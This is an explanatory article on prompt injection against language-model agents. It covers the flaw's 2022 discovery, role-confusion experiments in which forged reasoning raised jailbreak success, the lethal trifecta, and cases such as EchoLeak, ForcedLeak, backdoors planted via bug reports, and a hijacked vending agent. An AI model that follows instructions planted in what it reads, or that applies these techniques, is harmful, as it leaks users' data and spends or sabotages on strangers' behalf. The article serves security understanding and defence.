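# Prompt injection attacks on AI systems, and the forecasts that one would make major news

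## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker writes text that the software will give the model to summarise, translate or search, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Security researchers have known of the flaw since 2022. Four years of work have reduced the attack but not eliminated it, as Luis Rijo wrote in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026).

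### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products have had further training to carry out requests in ordinary language. The sequence a model reads before producing its next output is its context window. The window has a limited size, and it holds all the information available to the model beyond what it learned in training.

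A company that builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that goes into the window before anything the user types. A shop's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about orders and to stay polite. Developers can also give a model tools, which are functions outside the model for tasks such as searching the web, sending email, running code or making payments. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software then carries out the request and adds the result to the window as text. A language model that can act through tools is called an agent.

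Halfway through a task, an agent's context window holds many kinds of text. Rijo lists the system prompt, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions, the output of each tool call, and any web pages, emails, reviews or support tickets the software has fetched. The developer and the user each wrote some of this text, and strangers may have written the rest.

### An email addressed to the assistant

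Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise the five messages that arrived overnight. Four are ordinary, but the fifth, from a stranger, contains a line asking the assistant to write the whole summary in rhyming verse.

The software now combines the system prompt, Maria's request and the five messages into one long text. That text contains two requests about the summary, Maria's and the stranger's, both in plain English. If the model acts on the stranger's request, Maria gets her morning's email in couplets. This is a complete prompt injection, although it does little harm. The stranger needed only Maria's email address and didn't have to break into any system.

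The trick does not always work. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out that language models do not do exactly the same thing every time, and that a developer can make the trick less likely to succeed by telling the model in the system prompt to disregard such requests. It could still work, because an attacker can phrase the request in endlessly many ways.

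Maria's verse is harmless because her assistant can only write. If it could also send mail, a stranger's instructions could make it do real damage. In a December 2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison described an imaginary assistant, Marvin, that reads its owner's inbox and finds a message asking it to send the owner's password-reset links to the sender and then delete the evidence. The flaw is the same in both cases, but the harm depends on what the developer has allowed the assistant to access.

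The same thing can happen without an attacker. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by Willison, describes a demonstration chatbot that a programmer built in 2024 to answer questions from the documentation for one of Willison's software projects. When asked for the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The documentation included a sample exchange in which a user told a model to play a gerbil. The search step had retrieved that passage as the closest match to the question, and the model followed the instruction in it.

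### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application. For example, a translation website might paste whatever a visitor types beneath the developer's instruction to translate it into French. A visitor who asks for a poem about pirates may get the poem instead of a translation. Any harm falls on the developer, who may lose control of the product or have the system prompt, which some businesses treat as a trade secret, revealed in the output.

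In indirect prompt injection, a third party who never interacts with the application directly puts instructions in content that the model will fetch or receive, such as a web page, an email or a file. The victim is the model's own user. The stranger in Maria's case is this kind of attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea in February 2023. Greshake and colleagues wrote that people had until then assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. That assumption had recently become unsafe because, in the few months after ChatGPT's release, companies had connected models to search engines, office software and plugins, which exposed them to text written by anyone. Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the company's browser. Instructions on the page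 steered the assistant even when the text was invisible to the user.

David C gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter, who is the user, ends up with a bad shortlist. The other candidates also lose out, though they never used the system.

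A prompt injection can be indirect even when the user enters it. Greshake and colleagues also describe an attacker who slips an instruction into text on a web page, knowing that visitors will copy the passage and paste it into a chatbot. This still counts as indirect injection because an outsider wrote the instruction and the user is the one harmed.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection in that the user tries to make a model break its own rules, with no third party involved. Probably the best-known example is the user who asked ChatGPT to play a late grandmother who used to recite napalm recipes at bedtime, which worked for a while. According to Willison, the usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot for the company that made the model; in the worst case, the user gets real help with a crime against someone else.

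The distinction matters to anyone buying protection. Willison compares the napalm request with a message asking an email assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. A filter trained on jailbreaks would probably catch the first and miss the second, because the second is an ordinary request that the mailbox's owner might make, and it is an attack only because it came from someone else.

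Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. Some products keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who persuades the model to ignore those rules has used direct injection to jailbreak it. Specialists also define the terms differently. The security company Pillar Security notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) instead defines prompt injection as involving a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Read strictly, that definition excludes direct injection, including the demonstration that made the flaw famous.

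### Discovery and naming in 2022

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, found the flaw on 3 May 2022 in GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many developers were then building on. Cefalu had given the model classification tasks, which involve sorting texts into categories. Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). According to an earlier version of that account, Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and some suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. Preamble called the flaw "command injection" and did not disclose it publicly for over four months.

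The flaw was already public by then. In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside had posted a series of examples on Twitter. In the first, he instructed GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that GPT-3 must translate it anyway, but GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

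Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack on 12 September. He wrote that Goodside had posted his examples the day before, but the copy of the tweet in the AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) is dated the 12th, presumably because of a time zone difference. Willison has claimed only to have coined the term, not to have discovered the attack. His post explained that the attack mattered to software developers because they were already selling products that added a customer's text to a prewritten prompt, all of which were vulnerable. He also showed that a similar request would make GPT-3 reveal its prompt.

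On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet about remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat gibberish, disclose its instructions and announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. On 22 September Preamble published its correspondence with OpenAI. The next day Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment on Schneier on Security (2022), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier. Cefalu's reasons for speaking up were that the flaw was in the news and that people had now used it against a real target. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi's (2022) write-up for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events, with Cefalu reporting the flaw privately in May and Goodside reporting it publicly in September.

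### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, one of the oldest attacks on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written program inserts whatever a visitor types into a form directly into the code of its query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL in a name field can then get the database to run it, and so read or erase records without authorization.

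SQL injection closely resembles Goodside's translation example. In both cases, a developer joins trusted and untrusted text into a single string, and the system acts on a part that the developer thought of as only content. Willison treats this joining as the defining feature and does not count an attack without it as prompt injection. The comparison also helps assign responsibility. SQL injection is a weakness of the application, not of the person who types into it, so a developer who knows that history and hears the name "prompt injection" will look at what text the application combines.

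The comparison misleadingly suggests a cure. Database programmers solved their problem by sending the query and the visitor's data through separate channels, and in 2022 Willison hoped that OpenAI might offer something similar. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models, which have no separate channel for data. David C thinks the analogy is dangerous for this reason, having met many experienced web-security people who assume prompt injection is a familiar problem with a familiar fix.

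David C keeps the historical part of the comparison with SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. The attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites but few of those sites were protected, and it took a decade of breaches before better habits and safer defaults made the attack rare. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow. The precedent is less encouraging to forecasters as a guide to timing, since more than ten years passed between the first descriptions and the peak.

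### The expected incident

People expect prompt injection to cause a famous incident because the attack takes little skill, no complete fix exists, and the systems exposed to it keep gaining access to mailboxes, files and money. Researchers have understood the flaw since 2022, but it is hard to say whether such an incident has happened yet. Willison told RedMonk in 2023 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet lost money to a prompt injection, but that it seemed inevitable someone would. He doubted people would take the problem seriously before a "headline grabbing attack". Similar predictions have followed. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, he predicts a security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

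The other half is harder, partly because "incident" can mean many things. The AI Incident Database lists the remote-work bot of September 2022, a prank that did no harm beyond embarrassing a startup. If that counts, the first incident came within a week of the technique being named. At the other extreme, OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", which doesn't rule out use on a smaller scale.

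Even a well-documented attack can be hard to classify. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" and had spent four years explaining it, applied it in August 2026 to a method that the researcher Johann Rehberger had used to make Anthropic's coding agent run hostile code. Rehberger reported that the method worked in 80% of attempts. A reader objected three days later that the agent had never followed a malicious instruction and had only done its ordinary work in a booby-trapped environment, and Willison agreed.

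## How can text that an agent reads take control of what it does?

Whatever happened in Rehberger's case, models can follow a stranger's text as an instruction because of the way they receive text.

### One sequence with labels

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that although a chat window shows a conversation as separate turns, the model receives everything in its context window, including its own earlier answers, as one continuous string. People can tell their own thoughts from another person's speech because only the speech comes in through their ears, but a model lacks this cue because its own words and everyone else's arrive through the same channel.

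Developers divide the string with role tags, which are markers that the software inserts to show whether each stretch of text came from the system prompt, the user, the model's previous answers or a tool. Models that reason before answering have another tag for that reasoning. A fetched web page goes under the tag for tool results.

The tags grew out of a formatting habit. In 2020, GPT-3 might respond to a simple sum with another sum, because it only continued the text it received. People learned to write prompts like a play script, with a speaker's name before each line, so that the most likely continuation of a question was an answer. ChatGPT turned the names into markers that software adds and users cannot edit. Engineers added the tags for tools and reasoning later, as they needed them, and according to Ye and colleagues, nobody planned the set as a whole.

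Each tag also carries a rank. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the system prompt, then to the developer, then to the user, and to tool results last. Under that ranking, a command on a web page should not override anything the user has asked for. Wallace and colleagues proposed the scheme in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, where a program can do anything to the machine. Operating systems dealt with that danger by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposed doing the same for text.

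A processor blocks an ordinary program from doing anything above its privilege level, but no component of a language model enforces roles this way. The role tag is one more token in the sequence, and the model learned how to respond to it in training, as it did with every other token. An outsider usually can't forge the tag, because the provider's software breaks a typed imitation into ordinary characters, so the labels are mostly correct. But even a correct label only influences the model's output and does not determine it. For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

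### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Parameterised queries protect databases from SQL injection by sending commands and data through separate channels. The programmer first gives the database a command with gaps in it. The database determines the structure of that command before filling the gaps with what the visitor typed, so nothing in the visitor's text can become part of the command. If someone types a fragment of SQL into the name field, the database treats it as a name.

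This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell exactly which characters form the command and which are a value inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that prompt injection resists the same fix because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from content, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

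David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions; "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour the user's requests, or mark outside material as data, but he describes both as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it quite likely that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

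A further difficulty, which better engineering would not remove, is that users often want a model to follow instructions in the material it reads. Maria might ask her assistant to book a room according to the directions in a colleague's email. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one task and an attack in another. Completely separating commands from content would therefore prevent the assistant from doing some of the work people bought it for.

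Some researchers are trying to make models separate instructions from data, at least partly. A model begins by converting each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a given word normally gets the same vector whoever wrote it. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the vectors of all text marked as data, so "send" in a web page enters the model with different numbers from "send" in a user's request. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. They still process both kinds of vector in the same later layers, so the design makes a model less likely to treat data as instructions but doesn't separate the two as strictly as a database does.

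### A proof about perfect protection

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that a model of the usual design cannot guarantee perfect protection by itself. The first part of the proof is about guessing. Take a vector from inside the model and try to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guesser goes wrong with probability

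½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how little the two groups of vectors overlap. At 0 the groups are identical and the guesser does no better than chance, while at 1 they don't overlap at all and the guesser is always right. At 0.98 the guesser is wrong 1% of the time. At the input to an ordinary model the groups must overlap, because the word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt as in a stranger's email.

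The second part concerns attention, the mechanism that updates the vector at each position by adding weighted contributions from other positions. Some of those positions hold trusted text and others untrusted text. The calculation behind a decision to call a tool therefore includes something from the stranger's email, unless the weight on the email is exactly zero. The last part is that training covers only finitely many of the endless ways people can encode the same content, so it cannot guarantee that the decision will stay the same for the rest.

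The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but not a model that fails once in ten million attempts. Pant and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that the two groups of vectors still overlap deep inside the model, where the surrounding text has altered them. The property at the centre of the proof is also slightly odd. It requires that two encodings of the same untrusted content always lead to the same decision, so a model that obeyed every command in untrusted content, in every encoding, would satisfy it.

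The proof does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate streams, or systems where a program outside the model decides on tool calls. Several current protections use such a program.

### Judging the speaker by style

The proof does not show how often real models confuse their sources, or what confuses them. Ye and colleagues ran experiments on both questions. They distinguish two ways a model might resist a command on a web page. It might identify the text as coming from a tool and give it no authority, whatever it says. Or it might match the command to attacks from its training. The first kind of resistance would also work against new attacks, but the second probably would not. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already suspected, in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), that defences teach models to memorise known triggers. A refusal looks the same in either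 case, so Ye and colleagues measured what happened inside the model.

They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording never changed, so any difference in the model's internal vectors had to come from the tag. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the vectors. For new text, the probe produces a score for each role, which shows how closely the model's vectors for that text resemble its vectors for text under that tag.

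The first test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, and the user's and assistant's lines scored 5% or less. When Ye and colleagues deleted all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had been trained to detect only the effect of tags and its scores should have collapsed without them. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The passage's style had the same internal effect as a tag, and it outweighed the actual tag when the two conflicted.

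The version of this test closest to prompt injection used 200 real conversations and four models with published weights. Ye and colleagues put what users had typed under the tool tag, as if it had come from a web page. If the tags determined how the models treated the text, its score as user text would fall to around zero.

| Model | Score as user text, correct tag | Score as user text, tool tag | Score as tool text, tool tag |
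|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag lowered every model's user score a little, but the effect was far too small for the tag to serve as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues call this failure "role confusion," in which text that sounds like a trusted source gains some of that source's authority.

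Ye and colleagues then built an attack to test whether the confusion changes what models do. For each of 313 harmful requests in a standard benchmark, a second language model wrote fake reasoning in favour of compliance, in the clipped style of the target model's own reasoning. They added this text to the user's message and tested six OpenAI models: two with published weights, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. The fake reasoning raised the attack's success rate from between 0% and 4% to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models, and to more than 80% for the other three. Models from three other developers were no more resistant.

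The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style and hardly at all on the quality of their arguments. Those that justified compliance with an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When Ye and colleagues had each forgery rewritten in normal language, keeping the argument but removing the verbal habits of the target's reasoning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Smoothing out the clipped sentence structure alone lowered it to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered it to 42%.

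The probe scores also fell after the rewriting. The forgeries had scored 79% as reasoning on average, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, presumably because they exaggerated its features. The rewritten versions scored 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

This is good evidence that the models were identifying their own reasoning largely by how it sounded, but weaker evidence about email assistants and web pages. The drop from 61% to 10% comes from messages in which the user supplied the forgery to get forbidden help, which is closer to a jailbreak than to an attack by a third party. It doesn't show that rewriting incoming email in a plain style would stop five attacks in six.

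Ye and colleagues tested the third-party case separately by giving an agent a web page to summarise that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The hidden command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% on the other models. When the page also included forged reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. In another experiment, they kept the hidden command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which declared that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest. The relationship remained after they controlled for the role each version declared. The mechanism therefore seems to extend to ordinary prompt injection, but this experiment shows only that the score predicts success, and the surrounding text could also have affected the outcome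 in some other way.

The probes need access to a model's internal vectors, and Ye and colleagues used them on only four models, none of them among the largest. Ye and colleagues report in their write-up that by June 2026 the leading closed models could mostly resist the forged reasoning. They think those models have learned to distrust reasoning that sounds wrong, including their own, but not to recognise where text comes from. This is an interpretation, because nobody outside the companies can run the probes on those models. The experiments show that the tested models did not reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text, but leave open whether a different training method could teach them to. Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models cannot do this, which is a slightly broader claim.

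Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Anthropic's Claude writes something that sounds like a command from the user and later treats it as one. An agent that has to ask permission before doing anything drastic could, in effect, approve its own request this way.

### From planted text to harm

Suppose Maria's assistant can now search her whole mailbox and send messages, and she asks it when a supplier's next delivery is due. A stranger has already emailed her about deliveries and included a request to forward some of her other emails.

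The planted text does nothing until Maria asks about the delivery. The software then searches her inbox for messages about deliveries and adds the best matches, including the stranger's, to the context window. The model continues from that text, and what it writes may follow the stranger's instructions as well as Maria's, or instead of them. To follow the stranger's, the model writes a request to the mail tool in the usual format. Because the request is valid and comes from Maria's assistant, the software sends the email with her permissions. Someone else now has her correspondence, even though she may have received a good answer about the delivery.

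Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of an attacker who has less. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable", because they have no dependable way to make that check. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

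Each link can fail. The stranger's email might never match one of Maria's questions, the model might ignore the request, or the assistant might have no tool to carry it out. In Rehberger's disputed case, the link missing was the model following a hostile instruction, though the agent still ran hostile code. But an attacker can easily try many times. If each message independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who sends a hundred has about an 87% chance that at least one will work.

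Because each tool result goes back into the context window, an injected instruction that the agent follows can also lead it to fetch more text from the attacker, which may contain further instructions.

### The first systematic account

Greshake and colleagues described most of this chain in February 2023, when hardly any product had the tools to complete it. Their paper provided the first taxonomy of attacks by outsiders, organised by how the text gets in, what harm it does and whom it affects. In one method of entry, a short instruction tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Their central claim was that a model with tools does something close to running a stranger's program when it processes a stranger's text.

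To test this, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and save notes to memory. Its tools returned prepared content, so it could not affect any real system. In one demonstration, an email led the assistant to look up the owner's contacts and forward the email to them, which could affect other assistants. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its memory. After they reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read its notes and was compromised again.

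The researchers tested Bing Chat on their own web pages, which only their browser could open. One page was designed to discover the user's real name, as a government might want to do with an anonymous journalist. Its hidden text stated that aim but suggested no method. After a question about the weather, Bing Chat asked the supposed journalist about their plans, their work and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link containing a code based on that name, so a click would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. At that time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not react to the same kind of text on a web page.

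The paper reports no success rates, and its selected examples show that the attacks can work but give little idea of how often. One of the weaker results came from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Instructions in the comments of an imported file could affect its suggestions, but much less so inside a larger project, where many other files share the limited context window. Even so, the paper's list of possible harms has held up well. It includes data theft, fraud, the spread of malware, slanted summaries and deliberate disruption.

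### The lethal trifecta

Data theft has received the most attention, partly because Willison gave a simple test for when it is possible. In June 2025 he used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs the untrusted content to get an instruction to the agent, the private data to have something worth stealing, and a way to send information out to collect it.

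This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If Maria's assistant had no access to anything confidential, it could read hostile email and have no secrets to leak. It could also handle her private files safely if everything it read came from people she trusted. And if it had both the files and the hostile email but no way to send information out, the stolen information would get no further than Maria's own screen.

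All three are hard to remove in practice. Access to private data is usually the reason for having an assistant. Untrusted content includes every incoming email, most web pages, and documents that someone else has edited. Ways for data to get out are easy to overlook because a tool can leak data without sending messages. When software requests a web address, the owner of that address receives the request, and the address itself can contain private data. Data can leak this way when software loads an image or when the user clicks a link.

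When researchers reported such a flaw in a commercial product, the company usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is often the least disruptive fix, since a product can still be useful if it can't load pictures from unknown sites. The model may still follow the planted text, but it can no longer send anything out. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the problem between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard.

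A company can do this only for a product whose parts it controls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets users plug tools from different suppliers into one assistant. A user might assemble the trifecta without noticing by connecting a tool that reads private files and another that reads public web pages, each harmless on its own. Occasionally a single tool provides all three parts, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official MCP tool, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

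The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft, but people sometimes take it for a general safety test. An assistant that can't send data out can still delete files or change a figure in a report. One with no private data can still mislead its user, as Maria's assistant did when it put her summary into verse. Cutting off untrusted content prevents these harms too, because strangers then have no way to plant instructions in what the agent reads. But untrusted content is also the hardest of the three to give up for an assistant whose job is to read mail.

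### EchoLeak

The best-documented example in a major product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Researchers at the security company Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim and Microsoft kept the flaw confidential until June, when the fix was complete.

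Copilot had access to private data in the user's mailbox, personal cloud storage, Office files and Teams chat history, and on the organisation's internal sites (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched these sources and added to its context window whatever seemed relevant. Anything in the window was at risk, including the earlier conversation.

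Only employees could talk to Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, which let untrusted content in. An attacker needed to send only one message, and the employee didn't have to open it. Aim's message got past the classifier Microsoft had to detect injected instructions. Ravia argues that such messages are inherently hard to catch because instructions to a machine can look just like ordinary instructions between colleagues.

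The press's description of EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack is accurate but easy to misunderstand. In Goldman's account, Copilot scanned the mailbox in the background and acted on the message. In Ravia's more technical report, the employee first asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering it. The employee didn't click on anything or do anything unusual, but did have to use Copilot. Aim wrote the email so that many different questions about office life would bring it up.

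The attack could send private information out through an image in Copilot's answer. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, and if the image's web address contained private information, loading it sent that information to the attacker. Microsoft had anticipated this too. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page accepted images only from approved sites, but Aim found gaps in both measures. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, treat the case as a chain of such bypasses, in which no single failure would have been enough. Aim could also get Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

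Aim gave two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia reported that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. The shorter *EchoLeak* page from Aim Labs, the company's research group, lists two protections. Organisations could set Copilot to ignore outside email, or label sensitive documents to restrict their use. Aim Labs also wrote that the default configuration left organisations exposed. The shorter page is probably more accurate, because ignoring outside email would have removed the untrusted content.

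Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It tried a fix in April and found related problems in May, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, told Goldman that five months was on the very high side. He said some of the delay arose because the problem was new and the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said it had updated its products to mitigate the issue and was adding further defences, but it did not claim to have trained the model to distinguish an employee's request from a stranger's.

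EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft said it had acted on Aim's report before the flaw affected any customers, and Aim knew of none either. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, according to the catalogue entry that GCVE (2025) republishes. These statements are not entirely independent, because Microsoft ran the service and was in the best position to check. The attack could also hide its traces from the user, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody was attacked. Still, there is no sign that anyone other than researchers used it, which makes it a proof of concept against a real product.

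Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the American government's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5. Both scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's is higher because the company also counted some risk of altered data and judged that the damage could spread beyond the component that contained the flaw.

Opinions differed on how new EchoLeak was. Aim called it the first zero-click attack on an AI agent and traced it to a basic design fault, which Gruss described as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process". Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of something researchers had already found in a dozen products, and another example of the lethal trifecta. The two views are compatible, because Aim's route through Microsoft's defences was new but the underlying weakness was the one Goodside had shown in 2022 with a French translation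 prompt. Microsoft closed Aim's route, then in August 2026 patched another flaw in Copilot. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), that flaw allowed attackers to steal data from connected applications and could leave lasting false entries in the assistant's memory.

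## What crimes could prompt injection serve?

An attacker could have used EchoLeak to steal a company's private files, but would still have had to find a way to make money from them. A criminal could use other agents to install malware, if the agents can run code, or to spend money, if they have a payment card.

Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers, who usually attack their own accounts or a simulation. Their results show that a product was vulnerable, but not that any criminal exploited the flaw. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), by Brodt, Feldman, Bruce Schneier and colleagues, has the broadest collection, covering 36 attacks on language-model products between February 2023 and January 2026. The most common aim was to extract private data.

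### Stolen data and extortion

To steal data, an attacker needs an agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The victims are the organisation that holds the data and the customers or employees it describes, who may never have used the agent. The conventional equivalent is a breach by malware that searches a computer for passwords and files. With injection, the attacker doesn't have to install malware or steal a password first. The agent, which the company bought to find the right file among thousands, also does the searching.

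In July 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, the agents Salesforce sells to businesses. They entered the hostile text in a web form for potential customers, which anyone could fill in. Agentforce's list of approved domains still included one whose registration had expired. Brodt and colleagues report that an attacker could buy such a domain for $5 and have customer records sent there.

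Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that a year later, in September 2026, the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three more flaws in Agentforce. A stranger's form entry could again hijack the agents and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August.

Prompt injection also puts private individuals at risk. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could leak a user's personal information. A 2024 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot stole one-time login codes, which could help a thief get into other accounts.

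In extortion, the thief threatens to publish the stolen data unless its owner pays. The hijacked agent is needed only to steal the data, and the rest is ordinary blackmail. None of the 36 cases included a ransom demand, which is unsurprising because researchers carried them out.

### Malicious code and software supply chains

An attacker who wants to plant malicious code needs an agent that can run commands or change a program. Coding agents can do both and often have access to passwords and keys. They were the target in seven of the 21 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected from 2025 and January 2026, more than any other kind of product.

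An attack on a developer may also harm people who use the developer's code. Most programs include components that other people wrote, so a malicious change to a popular component reaches everyone who installs the update. Specialists call this a supply-chain attack. The attacker usually steals a maintainer's password or spends months earning the maintainers' trust. Prompt injection could make both unnecessary, because anyone can file a bug report on a public project, and a coding agent may read it.

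In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that text in a bug report could lead GitHub Copilot to add a backdoor, a hidden way in for an outsider, to a software project. The backdoor could also pass code review, the usual protection in which a second person checks the change.

An attacker can also get an agent to remove a protection. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models. Cross reports that in one simulation, a forged system note led a coding agent to delete the security scan from a build script, the file that controls how a program is assembled. The agent added no malicious code, so a reviewer checking for it would have found nothing.

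Sometimes attackers use prompt injection only to gain access. In two cases that Brodt and colleagues describe, the hijacked agent ran code that installed conventional remote-control malware, after which the attacker no longer needed the model. An investigator might well later record the attack as a malware infection. A real attacker compromised the coding tool Cline in 2026, so this kind of crime is no longer limited to demonstrations.

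### Payments and cryptocurrency

An attacker who wants to take money directly needs an agent that can make payments, set prices or sign transfers. The victim is the owner of the account or shop. The closest conventional crime is invoice fraud, in which someone poses as a supplier and persuades an employee to pay into a new account. An employee might find the request odd and phone the supplier, but an agent may not. The payment also comes from the customer's software and uses the customer's permissions, so a bank looking for stolen cards has fewer signs of fraud to detect.

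Some AI agents already have this access through browsers. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* notes that the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser can send emails, open cloud files and initiate transactions much as a logged-in user can.

The clearest demonstration involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent that managed prices, stock and customers' orders. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls and revise its attacks. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

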